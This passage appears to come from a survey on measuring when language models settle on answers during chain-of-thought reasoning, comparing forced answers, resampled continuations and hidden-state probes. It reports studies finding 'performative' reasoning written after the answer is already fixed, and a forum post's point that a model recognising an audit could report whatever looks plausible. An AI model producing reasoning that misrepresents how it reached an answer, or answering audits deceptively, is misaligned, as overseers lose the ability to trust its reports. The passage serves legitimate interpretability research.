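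A low probability for 11:55 in the immediate readout therefore doesn't show that the model can't reach the answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B puzzles in which it had to pick one of several candidates. It was right 17.8% of the time when it answered directly, the same as guessing, and 51.1% when it reasoned first.

A readout taken after the reasoning has the opposite problem, because the model's probabilities are now conditional on the text it has just written. The model may give its answer a probability near 1. If the reasoning ends with "so it surfaces at 12:30", the model will probably give 12:30 nearly all the probability, much as it would if someone else had written the sentence. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, gave models partial reasoning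 that had led another model to a wrong answer on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. When the models had to answer at once, they repeated the other model's mistake 28% to 51% of the time after the first fifth of the reasoning, and 50% to 66% after four fifths.

### Averaging over chains of reasoning

To find out how likely a model is to reach an answer by reasoning, researchers average over the chains of reasoning it might write. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) gives the formula and distinguishes the result from the probability without reasoning:

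$$\bar{P}(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(y \mid x, z_i)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer and $z$ is a chain of reasoning. The researcher samples $n$ chains, reads the answer's probability after each one, and takes the average.

Suppose the immediate readout gives 11:55 a probability of 0.30. The researcher then samples 20 chains. In 17 of them the model counts five intervals, and the readout after the reasoning gives 11:55 a probability of 0.99. In the other three it counts six intervals, and 11:55 gets 0.01. The average is

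$$\frac{17 \times 0.99 + 3 \times 0.01}{20} = 0.84$$

with a standard error of about 0.08.

The 0.30 reflects what the model can work out before it writes anything. The 0.84 estimates how likely the model is to end up with 11:55 if it reasons. It doesn't measure how sure the model is at the end of any one chain, because every chain ended with a probability of 0.99 or 0.01. Counting the final answers in this example would have given almost the same result, 17 out of 20. Reading the probabilities helps more when some chains leave the model unsure of the answer.

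Even when the reasoning determines which answer is most probable, the order of the other candidates may depend more on the model's prior leanings than on the reasoning. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) separated these two influences on ambiguous tasks. The reasoning text accounted for 99% of the variance in accuracy, but the model's leanings accounted for over 80% of the variance in how it ranked the options.

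### Following an answer through the reasoning

Researchers can also track the probability of an answer while the model reasons. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, cut chains of reasoning short to test whether the model had already reached its conclusion. Ballon and colleagues turned this into a series of readouts:

1. Have the model write its full reasoning, and save the text.
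2. Cut the text after 10% of its tokens, after 20%, and so on.
3. Give the model the question and each partial text, add the marker that ends the reasoning, and read the probabilities of the answer letters at the next token.

They did this with five Qwen3 and gpt-oss models. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose from 31–42% without reasoning to 49–73% with all of it. Extra text might raise accuracy just by being longer or by looking like reasoning, so they also replaced the reasoning with other text of the same length. These are the changes in accuracy across the models on GPQA Diamond and a second test, MMLU-Pro:

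| Text before the answer | Change from no reasoning (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| Reasoning about another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

Most of the gain came from the content of the reasoning about the question. But the models also became more confident when they were wrong, so a rising probability doesn't show that the model is getting closer to the correct answer.

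In resampling, the researcher cuts the text at the same points but lets the model finish its reasoning, many times over, and counts the final answers. This estimates the average in the formula above, with the partial reasoning added to the question. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, use it to define when a model commits to an answer. If $p_j(a)$ is the share of answer $a$ after $j$ tokens of reasoning, the commitment point is

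$$k^* = \min\{k : \text{some } a \text{ has } p_j(a) \geq \tau \text{ for all } j \geq k\}$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold such as 0.8. If the leading answer drops below the threshold later on, the model had not yet committed.

Forcing and resampling can give different results at the same point in a chain. After "There are five intervals", a forced answer may still be wrong because the model hasn't multiplied yet, while nearly every continuation goes on to reach 11:55. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 20 chains from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Forced answers changed most after sentences containing calculations. With resampling, the most important sentences were those containing a plan or a reversal of an earlier step, since the calculations often followed from them. Resampling takes a lot of computation, because a chain of average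 length (144 sentences) needs about 14,000 continuations at 100 per sentence.

A probe reads the hidden states at the point where the reasoning is cut off, and adds no text. In *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues (2025) instead interrupted models and asked for their confidence. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, a forum post, objects that a model which recognises an audit could report whatever looks plausible, which is another reason to prefer a probe.

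However, a probe can pick up the candidate a model is about to name rather than the one it will choose, because the hidden states have to encode the next name in either case. Han and colleagues tested this by training two probes on the same positions in Qwen3.5-4B, just before the model first named a wrong candidate. One probe predicted the candidate the model would name next and was right 96.6% of the time. The other predicted the final answer and was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. In Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, the final answer was instead easier to read than the next mention. The reason for this reversal isn't known, since the model, the task and the type of probe all differed between the two tests.

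### Forum experiments that found late answers

*Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* tested how early a probe could detect the right answer. Gemma 3 27B reasoned for an average of 260 tokens about each of 500 MMLU-Pro questions, which had been cut down to two options. Linear probes read single hidden states from the last 100 tokens. Their accuracy stayed near 50% until the last 40 tokens and reached the model's own accuracy only in the last 10. The post concludes that the model uses the text as a scratchpad and works out the answer at the end.

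An earlier forum experiment applied all three methods to five Qwen1.5 models answering simple three-option arithmetic questions. The 4-billion-parameter model got 42% right without reasoning and 88% with it. At the end of each sentence of reasoning, the experimenter sampled ten continuations, forced an answer with the words "The answer is", and ran linear probes. When the original reasoning reached the right answer, almost all the continuations did too, even those sampled from the start, except in the smallest model. But answers forced 60% to 80% of the way through the reasoning were barely more accurate than those forced at the start, and the probes stayed close to chance until the model had calculated the result.

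These results are compatible. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper will nearly always get the same product, but doesn't know it when they start. Similarly, when most resampled continuations reach the same answer, the outcome is predictable, but this is not evidence that the model already has the answer.

The probes' failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because each one read a single token. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also found that single-token probes did little better than chance, but that attention probes, which combine the hidden states of all the text so far, could often predict the final answer.

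### When is the answer settled?

Boppana and colleagues made the most direct comparison of forced answers, probes and the written reasoning, using DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used a third model to classify, at each point, whether the text so far indicated a final answer. On MMLU, where most questions test recall, forced answers and attention probes predicted the final choice well from the beginning, long before the text indicated it. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

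They call the reasoning on easy questions "performative". On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave the model's eventual answer a probability of over 90% from the first step, while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. But a probe can also give a high probability to an answer that the model later drops. On a question about Python, it gave 90% to an option that fitted Python 2. At step 38 the model identified the question as being about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched answers. A high probability early on shows which answer is most likely at that point, but the remaining reasoning may still be a check that could have changed it.

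Other studies from 2026 found that models settle on an answer anywhere from before the first word of reasoning to the very end. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made models give an answer after every sentence of reasoning. Averaged over four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of cases, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe on the hidden states and could sometimes predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. Pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test, so in those cases the early signal was more than a correlation.

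In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), by contrast, fewer than 5% of the answers that ended up correct were already correct after the first step. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that can choose not to act. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, probes predicted the decision no better than the text did, with an AUC of at most 0.68. At the end the AUC was 0.976, but by then a probe may only be detecting the conclusion the model has already written.

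Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of questions. If a model can already answer without reasoning, reasoning is unlikely to change its answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, excluded those cases by keeping only chains in which reasoning had turned a wrong answer into a much more confident one. Even then, the answer often settled early and abruptly. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump in confidence after a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. That jump came after 43% to 68% of the tokens, depending on the test, and after only 13% to 23% in Gemma 4.

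Scalena and colleagues conclude that the text after this jump has little or no effect on the answer. They tested this by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about competition mathematics. With 20% of the numbers changed, the answer stayed the same 95% of the time when the changes came after the jump and 61% when they came before it. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 72% and 27%. The earlier text clearly matters more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. When the earlier numbers were changed, the model was not shown the later text, so it could not use that text to correct the errors. The later text also has some effect, since changing half its numbers changed 28% of the answers.

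### How forcing an answer disturbs the measurement

A forced answer is the answer a model gives when someone interrupts its reasoning. It can be misleading, because the model has to answer even if its reasoning hasn't reached an answer yet. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) interrupted a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model every 64 tokens as it worked on a mathematics problem. The model gave the same wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row, but reached the right answer, 46, when allowed to continue.

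Across 1,500 chains from that model, the researchers looked for the first point at which three forced answers in a row agreed and contained no hedging word such as "wait". The agreed answer was right 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the finished chains. Two people examined 134 cases from an earlier run in which the forced answers had agreed on something wrong. The model had actually settled on the wrong value in only 25% of them. It had not converged on any answer in 57%, and the format of the forced answer had caused the error in 19%. An answer can therefore stay the same across many cuts because researchers keep asking for it in the same way.

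The simplest check is to vary the wording, as with stems, by using two different prompts to force an answer at the same point in the reasoning. Mo and colleagues did this for two models and three sets of mathematics problems. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time, compared with 16% in the final third. Neither wording was noticeably more accurate, so one bad prompt doesn't explain the early disagreement.

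Researchers should also force an answer after the complete reasoning and check that it matches the one the model gives by itself. Ballon and colleagues found a mismatch in Qwen3-8B. In 27% of its chains, the model used a mathematical command to put a box around the answer, which pushed the readout towards "A" and towards tokens that weren't answer letters. Accuracy fell over the last 10% of the reasoning, even though the model had more reasoning to use. The unmatched mass, the probability on tokens that aren't answer letters, rose at the same point, so reporting it wherever the reasoning is cut off would expose the problem.

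Finally, the researcher can let the model continue reasoning from a sample of the cuts. Ballon and colleagues gave models the first fifth of another model's failed reasoning on GPQA Diamond. The models were right 21% to 34% of the time when forced to answer immediately, and 43% to 68% of the time when allowed to continue reasoning. If a forced answer to the whale question is 12:30 but nearly all the continuations reach 11:55, the model had not settled on 12:30.
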